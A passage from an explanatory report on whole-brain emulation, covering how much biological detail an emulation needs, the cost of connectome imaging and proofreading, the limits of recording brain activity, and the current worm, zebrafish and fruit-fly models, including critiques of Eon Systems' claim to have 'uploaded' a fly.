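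An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore seem normal at first and then gradually change, as a person might while taking a drug for life. This might be tolerable in a generic emulation that only has to work, but it would be a serious failure for someone who hoped to go on living as the same person. Even so, an emulation may not need to track individual molecules. An inherited gene variant, for instance, is in nearly all of a person's cells, so one genetic test would find it.

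### What a wiring diagram omits

Synapses also differ in molecular ways that a wiring diagram does not show. Many are "silent" because they lack AMPA receptors, the proteins that produce most fast excitation. Silent synapses look the same as working ones in electron microscope images. A synapse's size and shape give some clues to its strength, but the existence of silent synapses suggests that a scan would also have to label receptors.

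Some signals do not follow the wiring. Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that can spread from the neuron that releases them to other neurons with a matching receptor. *C. elegans* has over 300 of them, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have identified 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. They also describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicated outside their synapses. Many of the fast effects seemed to depend on the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides, so these molecules can act quickly as well as slowly.

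The experiment supports Mandelbaum's point that a connectome alone is not enough. It may exaggerate the problem for larger animals, since a worm with so few neurons may rely more on chemistry for its flexibility. But humans have neuropeptides too, and scientists already knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need some undiscovered ones as well. They expected only minor problems in adding these to a model, because they would resemble the known ones. The worm experiments make this look optimistic, because modellers would also have to find out which neurons release each substance and which respond to it.

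The case for including glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is less certain. Glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and calcium waves spread through glial networks. Sandberg and Bostrom rated it only "possible" that an emulation would need glia. If glia were needed, the emulation might have to store at least ten times as much data, but the computation would grow by less because glial signals take seconds rather than milliseconds.

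Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons electrically. They appear to be relatively rare in mammals, although they occur in the retina and some other places. The two cells' membranes are only about 2 nanometres apart at a gap junction, so a scan with the workshop's 5-nanometre pixels might miss some junctions.

### Where neuroscientists think memories are

An emulation of a particular person would also have to preserve that person's memories. *What is memory?* (Poo) traces the leading theory to Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a memory is stored in a group of neurons whose connections grew stronger because they were active together. Since 2012, experimenters have tagged the neurons that were active while an animal learned, then made it recall the memory by activating those neurons with light. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* notes that the tagged neurons might only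 trigger recall of a memory stored elsewhere. The method also activates whole cells, so it cannot show which synapses matter. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) finds that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but conclusive evidence is still missing.

The 2016 collection that includes Poo's essay nevertheless declared a "clear consensus" that memories are in specific assemblies of synapses. To test this, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. They got replies from 33 of the 273 memory researchers they reached (12.1%) and 279 of the 3,830 people in the conference group (7.3%). About three-quarters of the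 312 respondents finished the survey.

Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But most also thought that reading a memory from a brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible because a synapse's strength depends on molecules such as its receptors.

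The respondents were less confident about what anyone could recover from a dead brain. Only 45.6% agreed that someone with far better science could read even one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain that included its biomolecules, while 32.1% disagreed. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked them to imagine a complete structural map of an animal's perfectly preserved brain, together with recordings of brain activity from other animals of its species. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that this could yield an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The estimate rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells.

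The main objection is that static structure is not enough without recordings of neural activity. When asked what else reading a memory might require, 46.5% of respondents chose measurements of changing neural activity, the most common answer. If they meant that long-term memories consist of ongoing activity, they are probably wrong, because long-term memories survive operations in which surgeons cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops. A scan might lose only what was in the person's mind at the time and some memories of the period just before.

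The objection that structure doesn't reveal how each neuron behaves is harder to answer. Different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity, but modellers still need fairly precise values within each combination. A simulated neuron built from rough measurements might therefore fire wrongly, and recordings from the same brain would help expose the mistake. Recordings from other animals might be enough if researchers could use them to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

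Some neuroscientists also doubt that memories stay in the same cells. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, particular neurons fire when an animal is in a particular place. Over time, different neurons come to represent the same place. The Transmitter asked eight scientists about this "drift", and all accepted that it is real but disagreed about what it does. Drift makes memories harder to decode because the code keeps changing, but it is less of a problem for emulation, which would copy the whole network as it was on one day without decoding anything.

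The survey is much better evidence than the workshop poll, but 40% is only a rough guide to opinion. Few of those invited replied, and some called their own answers "wild speculation". Estimates of the chance of decoding at least some memories from a preserved brain clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people gave an answer near the median of 41%. The median on that question was 30% among the memory researchers and 50% in the conference group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preserving people after death, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it is unlikely to have attracted enthusiasts for brain preservation in particular.

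### Experiments that could settle the level

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting every kind of data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, stimulate its neurons to see which others respond, and then map its wiring and molecules. With those data they could build a very detailed model and simplify it step by step, for instance by removing the neuropeptides or shrinking each branching neuron to a point. If the model failed to predict how the animal responds to new stimulation, they would know the removed detail mattered. Predicting ordinary activity is too easy a test, because many models can fit the same recordings.

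Learning needs a separate test. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal such as a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation keeps the trained response. Researchers could then try to teach the emulation something new and compare its progress with that of living animals. A model with fixed synapses might keep the trained response, but it would fail to learn anything new.

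If a level 4 model with neuromodulators behaved and learned like a fly, that much detail would be enough for a fly. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack some necessary detail or the measurements might be bad. Researchers would learn little about how to model spikes from a successful worm emulation, since most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire them. For mammals, researchers could start with the retina, which Sandberg and Bostrom recommend because it is accessible and relatively well understood. Researchers could show a living retina and its emulation the same images and compare the outputs, without emulating a whole mouse.

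## Can a human brain be scanned and its activity recorded?

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its structure and recordings of its activity. They make the map from a dead brain, and chemicals can preserve the tissue for as long as the work takes, so mapping a whole human brain is mainly a problem of cost and scale. Recording is harder because the brain has to be alive. Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in even a worm, and some of the obstacles to recording a brain as large as a human's are physical.

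### Making a connectome

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Researchers kill the animal while pumping chemicals through its brain to fix the tissue. They remove the brain and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell outlines visible under an electron microscope. They cut a large brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, cut the slabs into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and image every slice. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide, so researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across.

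Software then aligns the images to correct for slices that have shifted or stretched, and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces (a split error) or joins two neurons (a merge error). Human proofreaders look for and correct these errors.

Even rare tracing errors add up. If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices. Software that made one random mistake every 50,000 slices on average would trace only about 37% of such axons correctly. Some human axons are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

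The MICrONS project in the United States recorded and mapped the same cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* reports that one team recorded the tissue's activity while the mouse watched films, a second cut it into more than 25,000 slices and imaged them, and a third traced the neurons with AI. The software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons by January 2025.

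Researchers have finished whole connectomes only for brains much smaller than a human's. FlyWire, a map of a female fruit fly's brain, contains 139,255 proofread neurons. It took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), and about 33 person-years of proofreading. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

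### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for tracing neurons. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed a piece of brain in a gel, loosen the tissue chemically and add water. The gel then swells and pulls the tissue's molecules apart. If the tissue expands 16-fold in every direction, details that were 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate.

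Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues used this approach to trace all the neurons in a small block of mouse brain, and they describe their method, LICONN, in *Light-microscopy-based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They used tracing software developed for electron microscope images, followed by human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues rate the accuracy as comparable to that of the best electron microscopy. The table compares LICONN with the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once.

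| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Voxels of 10 nm or smaller | About 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth |
| Sustained speed | 100–200 million voxels per second | About 17 million voxels per second |
| Molecular information | Very little | Labels for chosen proteins |
| Equipment | Up to $10 million per microscope | A standard laboratory light microscope |
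| Mouse tissue densely traced | 1 mm³ | About 0.001 mm³ |

Expansion microscopy's great advantage for emulation is that it provides molecular information. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins typical of excitatory and inhibitory synapses, which let them tell the two apart. They also trained software to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the tissue's structure alone, which could reduce the number of labels a large scan needs. Other researchers have labelled more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. But Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of labels, and each round of staining and imaging adds time.

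LICONN is slow partly because its inventors used a standard microscope. A faster light microscope called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels per second, costs roughly $175,000–250,000 and has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour. However, those brains were expanded only threefold, and even with fourfold expansion the microscope resolves details no finer than 250 by 250 by 750 nanometres. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's sixteen-fold expansion, light microscopes could compete with electron microscopes on speed too.

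Researchers would also have to handle a lot of gel. Expanding tissue sixteen-fold in every direction increases its volume 4,096 times, so a mouse brain would swell to about two litres and a human brain to nearly five cubic metres. Researchers would have to cut the brain up first and make each piece swell by the same amount, and nobody has tried this with anything close to a whole human brain.

X-rays are another possibility because they can pass through much thicker tissue. Researchers have used them to see individual synapses, but only in small samples and with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) concludes that mouse connectomes "could soon come within reach" and that human ones are more distant.

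### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 mm³, rounded up slightly, which is 500 million billion voxels measuring 10 nanometres on each side. At 200 million voxels per second, imaging it would take about 80 years with one electron microscope, or four years with 20. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large and would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing within a decade would require about 19,000 microscopes, which could cost up to $190 billion before maintenance.

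These figures are optimistic because they assume the microscopes run day and night at the top of their sustained range. At half that speed, the human scan would need 38,000 microscopes for a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000. With LICONN's present equipment, the mouse scan would take about 370 microscope-years and the human scan about 890,000.

The figure of 20 microscopes for four years is a projection. As of December 2026, no laboratory has reported scanning a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution. The largest densely traced piece is still the MICrONS cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and current projects aim for 10 mm³. The Allen Institute in Seattle is leading one of several American efforts to scale up to a whole mouse brain. Despite its title, the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Brain-Wide Anatomy at Synaptic Resolution* describes using ExA-SPIM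 to follow individual neurons across the brain, not to trace all of them.

For humans, the record is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed the tissue during an operation for epilepsy. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). The first release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

Imaging a whole mouse brain at two bytes per voxel would produce about one exabyte of data, or a billion gigabytes. Imaging a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. By one estimate, all the digital storage in the world in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. The Allen Institute considers it impossible to image an entire human brain with electron microscopes because of the amount of data.

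A well-funded project could probably store the data from an electron microscope scan of a human brain, but it would have far more trouble finding the tens of thousands of microscopes needed. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce a scan of a human brain to about 20 exabytes. Imaging the brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits of raw data per second, or about 5 terabits per second after compression. Google has built data-centre networks that carry 13,000 terabits per second.

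### The cost of proofreading

E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, says human proofreading is the one major cost bottleneck in making connectomes. It has an interest in saying so because it develops technology meant to reduce proofreading, but independent figures support the claim. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion and imaging would cost $200–300 million, so proofreading made up more than 95% of the estimated cost. The whole project would have taken up to 17 years.

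A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread. A pyramidal neuron from a mouse's cortex, with its long and finely branched axon, takes about 40 hours, and that covers only the part of the axon near the cell. At $10 an hour, a typical rate for outsourced proofreading, this comes to $400 per neuron. Most mouse neurons are simpler, which is why the Wellcome estimate is only $100–300 per neuron.

PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google released in 2025, reduces this work. It proposes many ways to join fragments of neurons. A second model, trained on thousands of reconstructions that people had checked, then scores each result on whether it looks like a real neuron. Google's researchers found that the system increased the volume of tissue proofread per hour 84-fold. Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, which implies an old rate of 800.

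If these are hours of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would have taken 625 million hours at the old rate and would take about 7.4 million at the new one. At $10 an hour, the cost drops from $6.3 billion to about $74 million. The higher figure is close to the bottom of the Wellcome range.

This explains most of the difference between the estimates. The Wellcome Trust assumed that people would have to correct the tracing throughout the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) say that proofreading a mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion at current prices, but they expect AI to lower this a lot. Schons's 2026 estimate is $100 million spread over about five years, and he assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading. The estimated imaging time has hardly changed, going from about five years with 20 electron microscopes to four years.

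Automatic proofreading cannot explain the whole reduction, though, because $100 million is less than the Wellcome Trust expected to spend on imaging alone. Schons is also relying on expansion microscopy to make imaging cheaper, and LICONN has so far covered about one 500,000th of a mouse brain. Elsewhere in his essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome will cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, which is easier to believe. Google tested PATHFINDER on high-quality images, and a whole-brain scan with torn or missing slices would leave more errors for people to fix.

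E11 Bio's solution is to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers inject a mouse's brain with viruses carrying genes for 18 harmless marker proteins. Each neuron receives a random selection of these genes and makes the corresponding proteins, which act as a barcode along its whole length. After the mouse dies, the researchers expand the tissue fivefold and stain for the proteins in several rounds. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron across a gap of hundreds of micrometres, so a lost slice no longer matters much. In a block of about 0.01 mm³, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single-colour label.

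Eighteen markers allow at most 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations, so in a mouse brain around 270 neurons would share each barcode. That may be tolerable, because two neurons with the same barcode are usually far apart. Delivery is a bigger problem, because viruses injected into the bloodstream currently reach only 5–20% of the brain's cells, and some neurons make much more of the marker proteins than others. The neurons also have to make the proteins while alive, so barcoding a human brain would require genetically modifying a living person's brain.

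### How far costs would have to fall

| Connectome | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm connectome (1986), in today's money | about $16,500 |
| Recent fly and zebrafish larva projects | about $100 |
| Mouse, proofreading alone, before the latest AI tools | up to about $1,000 |
| Needed for a $1 billion mouse connectome | about $10 |
| Needed for a $1 billion human connectome | about $0.01 |

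The cost per neuron for small animals fell about 165-fold in four decades. At that average pace, a further 10,000-fold drop, from $100 to one cent, would take about 70 years. AI could make costs fall much faster for a while. An 84-fold improvement would reduce the cost of a mouse's pyramidal neuron from $400 to about $5, low enough for a $1 billion mouse connectome but 500 times too high for a human connectome at the same price.

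Even if proofreading were free, imaging would have to become hundreds of times cheaper for a human connectome to cost $1 billion. Multiplying the Wellcome Trust's imaging cost by 2,400 gives about $480–720 billion, or $6–8 per neuron. Schons's extrapolation of about $100 billion for the first human connectome comes to a little over $1 per neuron, which is still a hundred times the target.

### Recording a living brain

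Modellers use recordings of living neurons to work out properties that a scan does not show, such as how easily each neuron fires. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only in nearby neurons. The other main method is calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically modify neurons to make a protein that glows in response to calcium, and watch the glow through a microscope. They can follow up to a million neurons this way, but the glow takes about 40 to 150 milliseconds to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

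Newer proteins respond directly to a neuron's voltage and can reveal single spikes. They are dim, and the strong light needed to see them damages cells, so most recordings last only minutes.

Schons uses 200 samples per second from every neuron as the target for a complete recording. The table shows how close researchers have come, counting only methods that can distinguish single neurons.

| Animal | Widest recordings of single neurons | Samples per second | Data points per second at the 200-sample target |
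|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 150 neurons, half the total | 1.7 | 60,000 |
| Zebrafish larva | 70,000–80,000 neurons (calcium) | About 1 | 20 million |
| Zebrafish larva | 25,000–33,000 neurons (voltage) | About 200 | 20 million |
| Fruit fly | Upper third of the brain | 8–12 | 28 million |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million neurons, about 1.4% | 2 | 14 billion |
| Human | About 100 neurons, during surgery | Thousands | 17 trillion |

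The voltage recording in zebrafish is the most impressive because it reached the target rate of 200 samples per second for about a quarter to a third of the brain, although the published data come from a single fish. The mouse recording yields about two million data points per second, 1/7,000 of the number needed. The worm may not need 200 samples per second, since few of its neurons spike.

Even a small brain can be hard to record. A crawling worm bends its whole body and swings its head so quickly that software loses track of individual neurons. A fly's brain is full of tiny air tubes that scatter light. Zebrafish larvae are much easier to record. They are transparent, and because they breathe through their skin, researchers can hold them still in a gel for hours without paralysing them.

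In larger brains, the main obstacle to optical recording is that tissue scatters light. Ordinary fluorescence microscopes can image about 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres into the brain. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light that scatters less, reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres, and three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres but heat the tissue more. A human brain is about 93 millimetres from top to bottom. Two-photon and three-photon microscopes also scan from point to point, so recording more neurons leaves less time for each, which means a noisier signal or fewer samples per second.

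Electrodes can reach deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through. Even if each probe recorded a thousand neurons, recording a whole human brain would take 86 million probes. Functional MRI is harmless and covers the whole brain, but a typical fine-grained scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in each voxel and measures changes in blood oxygen that take about ten seconds.

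Nobody has a credible design for recording every neuron in a human brain, so a plan for human emulation should not depend on it. Zanichelli and colleagues go further, concluding that it is "permanently out of reach", but that is hard to know. Engineers have proposed scattering tiny implants through the brain, using ultrasound to power them and carry their signals out, and have tested larger versions in the nerves and muscles of rodents. In theory, ultrasound methods might one day record a whole mouse brain.

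### Inferring activity from structure

The proposed workaround is to predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which researchers can measure in a dead brain of any size. They would start by measuring activity, wiring and molecules in the same small animals. With enough of this data, a computer model might learn to predict how a neuron fires from its shape and proteins. Researchers could then apply the model to a scan of a mouse or human brain whose activity nobody had fully recorded.

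Neurons fall into recognisable types, and if cells of the same type follow similar rules, researchers may not need to measure every neuron's behaviour separately.

But the method is unproven, and Schons calls it speculative. Very few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal, and most of those lack the molecular labels that the method would probably need. For one of the best, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain, in a project that has cost more than $10 million since 2019. A model trained on data from such a fish might also fail on mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complex. And like any model fitted to recordings, it could reproduce them without capturing how the brain produces the activity, and then fail when the brain did something new.

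To test the idea on a small scale, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest measuring the electrical behaviour of neurons in a living mouse and then using expansion microscopy to map the receptors on those same neurons. This would show which molecules a model needs to predict how a synapse works. If a handful of molecular labels were enough, whole-brain scans could plausibly include them.

Something similar is possible with human cells, because surgeons sometimes remove living brain tissue and researchers can keep it alive long enough to record from it. Those recordings would test predictions about single neurons and small circuits, but not about a whole human brain, where small errors in billions of neurons could combine and nobody could record enough of the real activity to find them.

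## What can digital copies of animal brains do now?

As of December 2026, nobody has built a digital copy of an animal's brain that can do everything the animal can. The best models reproduce a few behaviours of a worm or a fly, and their builders had to guess many properties of the neurons. Models of mouse and human brains depend on even more guesswork, because researchers know little of their wiring.

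### Worms

Sceptics often ask why the worm *C. elegans* still has no emulation, although biologists mapped its connectome in 1986. Researchers now have about ten worm connectomes, covering both sexes and several stages of development. But these maps don't show how strong the connections are, and they often leave open whether a connection excites or inhibits. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of the worm and of the small network that controls a crab's stomach. Those studies found that knowing a circuit's wiring narrows down how it might work but doesn't settle how it does.

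Modellers could fill in the missing values from recordings of every neuron, but even the best recordings cover only half the neurons, and Schons reports that they cover less than a third in freely moving worms. The standard models of spiking neurons don't help much either, because few of the worm's neurons seem to spike.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, aims to simulate the whole worm in open-source software. Its simulated body can wriggle through fluid when the muscles contract in the right pattern, but the volunteers have not produced a simulated nervous system that generates the worm's full behaviour.

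BAAIWorm, which researchers in Beijing published in 2024, simulates 136 of the 302 neurons in the worm C. elegans, each with a realistic branching shape. Its builders fitted a handful of neurons to electrical measurements and used them as templates for the rest. They then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together as it does in recordings. The digital worm senses food and zigzags towards it, as living worms do. However, the builders also had to train the link between the neurons and the muscles, so the zigzag comes only partly from the worm's own wiring.

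### Zebrafish

Data on the larval zebrafish brain are more complete than models of it. Existing models mostly cover single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes in position or the one that makes a fish swim along with a moving background.

ZAPBench, a public benchmark from 2025, uses the recording of a fish larva's brain activity made by Harvard, Janelia and Google. A program receives a stretch of this activity and must forecast roughly the next 30 seconds. A program could do this well without containing any of the fish's wiring, so a high score would not make it an emulation. Once researchers have the same fish's connectome, they can test whether adding the real wiring improves the forecasts more than adding false wiring does.

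That connectome is nearly ready. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a preliminary release of the combined data in September, with a fully proofread map still to come. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes how the researchers laid the recording over the wiring diagram so they can look up a neuron's activity and connections together. A Harvard conference abstract, *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, already reports loops of connected neurons at several scales in a fish whose neurons researchers both recorded and mapped.

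Petkova, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, mapped a different larva. Their scan contains more than 180,000 cell bodies. They used genetic labels to mark which neurons are excitatory and which are inhibitory, information a modeller needs before running a simulation.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues built the best-tested model of a whole brain. It contains 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a female fruit fly. Every neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, a simple point neuron whose voltage *v* rises with input and otherwise leaks back to a resting value of −52 millivolts. The input *g* fades too, but faster:

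dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes the input *g* of each neuron downstream by

w = ± 0.275 mV × (number of synapses between the two neurons)

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign, positive for excitatory neurons and negative for inhibitory ones, comes from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275. They took the other numbers from earlier work and used the same values for every neuron. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

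The first tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the model's behaviour depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size and overall statistics.

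They also compared the model with living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no effect. The model was therefore 95% accurate, but predicting "no response" every time would have been 87% accurate, because few of the types had any effect.

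Other predictions were harder to get right by luck. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would deter flies from food, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted them. It also predicted that the neurons would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect to the same brain neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly.

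The experiments matched 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions. A fairer measure is the 84% that matched when the 106 predictions from the proboscis screen are excluded. This is impressive for a model with identical neurons and one tuned number.

Neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This may explain why the model missed the effect of an inhibitory cell type called Phantom, which probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model omits neuropeptides, along with gap junctions, the shapes of neurons, hunger and every kind of learning.

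The tests also covered very little of the brain. Even the strongest sugar signal made only 455 neurons fire, fewer than 0.4% of the total. The experiments support the model's accuracy for two reflex-like circuits, but they provide almost no evidence of how it would perform with the whole brain active, as in a living fly.

Other modellers have tried to fill in the missing values by training. Lappalainen and colleagues fixed the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and adjusted 734 unknown values until the network could detect motion, without training it on recordings of neurons. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that a simulated optic lobe from 2024 accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different images. This method needs a task that researchers know the circuit performs, which is easier to find for motion vision than for most of the brain.

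### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean off dust and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, now works at Eon.

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The engineers joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two take turns:

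1. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control steering, for instance, and another controls forward speed.
4. Controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into leg movements for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

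A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the brain and how strongly each command affects the body. They also added Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but call its activity "somewhat decorative" because it barely influences what the simulated fly does.

The brain model therefore selects walking, turning, grooming or feeding, but doesn't compute the leg movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do much of that computation, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script could produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, adds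 that a body with built-in balance and gait can make even random signals look like fly behaviour.

These critics are right that the video is not evidence of an upload, but it doesn't undermine the brain model, which the 2024 experiments support. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes a less accurate criticism, that the work lacks neurotransmitters and connection strengths. The model has rough versions of both, with neurotransmitters inferred from images and connection strengths from synapse counts.

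Eon's technical account does not explain the 91% figure, but it matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study. If it comes from that study, it mostly measures how accurately the model predicts the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons, not how well the virtual fly behaves. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that the behaviour needed checking against real data and that the virtual fly does not fly.

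In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon adviser Kenneth Hayworth says he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg stood by the claim but told The Verge that uploading comes in "different levels". On the 2008 roadmap's scale, an upload in the usual sense would be at least an individual emulation, with one animal's memories and habits. Eon's fly isn't close to that, because it combines data from several animals and cannot form long-term memories.

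### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that lifelike movement can prove little. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. Signals from the fly's joints reached the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network then learned by trial and error to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements that matched those of real flies.

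The result walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome. One reviewer thought the main purpose of *The digital sphinx* was to refute Eon. The comparison is imperfect, because Eon used ready-made controllers and did not train a new network to interpret the brain's output. In both cases, though, most of the walking skill came from outside the connectome.

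In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley says modellers should check whether a random connectome would produce the same behaviour. Shiu and colleagues ran a test of this kind by shuffling their model's weights, and their feeding circuit passed. Eon's account describes no such test for the embodied fly.

### Flies that play video games

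The male fly connectome, which Janelia, Google and others published in September 2026, removes one of Eon's obstacles. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and it includes the nerve cord, so a modeller can now follow signals from the eyes through the brain to the motor neurons in a single animal.

Within days, hobbyists connected the map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of *Doom* in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity operates the controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In another demonstration, Mario jumps and repeatedly walks into walls.

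In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not form a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the *Beat Saber* demonstration, in which a simulated fly slices blocks in time to music, said that the fly had learned one song too closely and could not play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other developers trained a flexible program to interpret the connectome's output, or changed the strengths of the connections themselves until the fly played well. Either kind of training could produce the skill regardless of the fly's wiring.

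According to Mineault, making an intact connectome sense and act by itself is still a research problem. Besides the electrical properties that a connectome omits, modellers need to know which muscle each motor neuron moves and what each sensory neuron detects. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another fly map that provides part of this information by tracing the links between the nervous system and the rest of the body. The article reports that local circuits share control of behaviour with the brain. If so, replacing everything below the brain with ready-made controllers leaves out much of what governs a fly's behaviour.

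Success with flies may also not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring explains much of their behavior, whereas learning plays a larger role in how a mammal's cortex works. A model without learned values could therefore work tolerably for a fly but fail for a mouse.

### Mice

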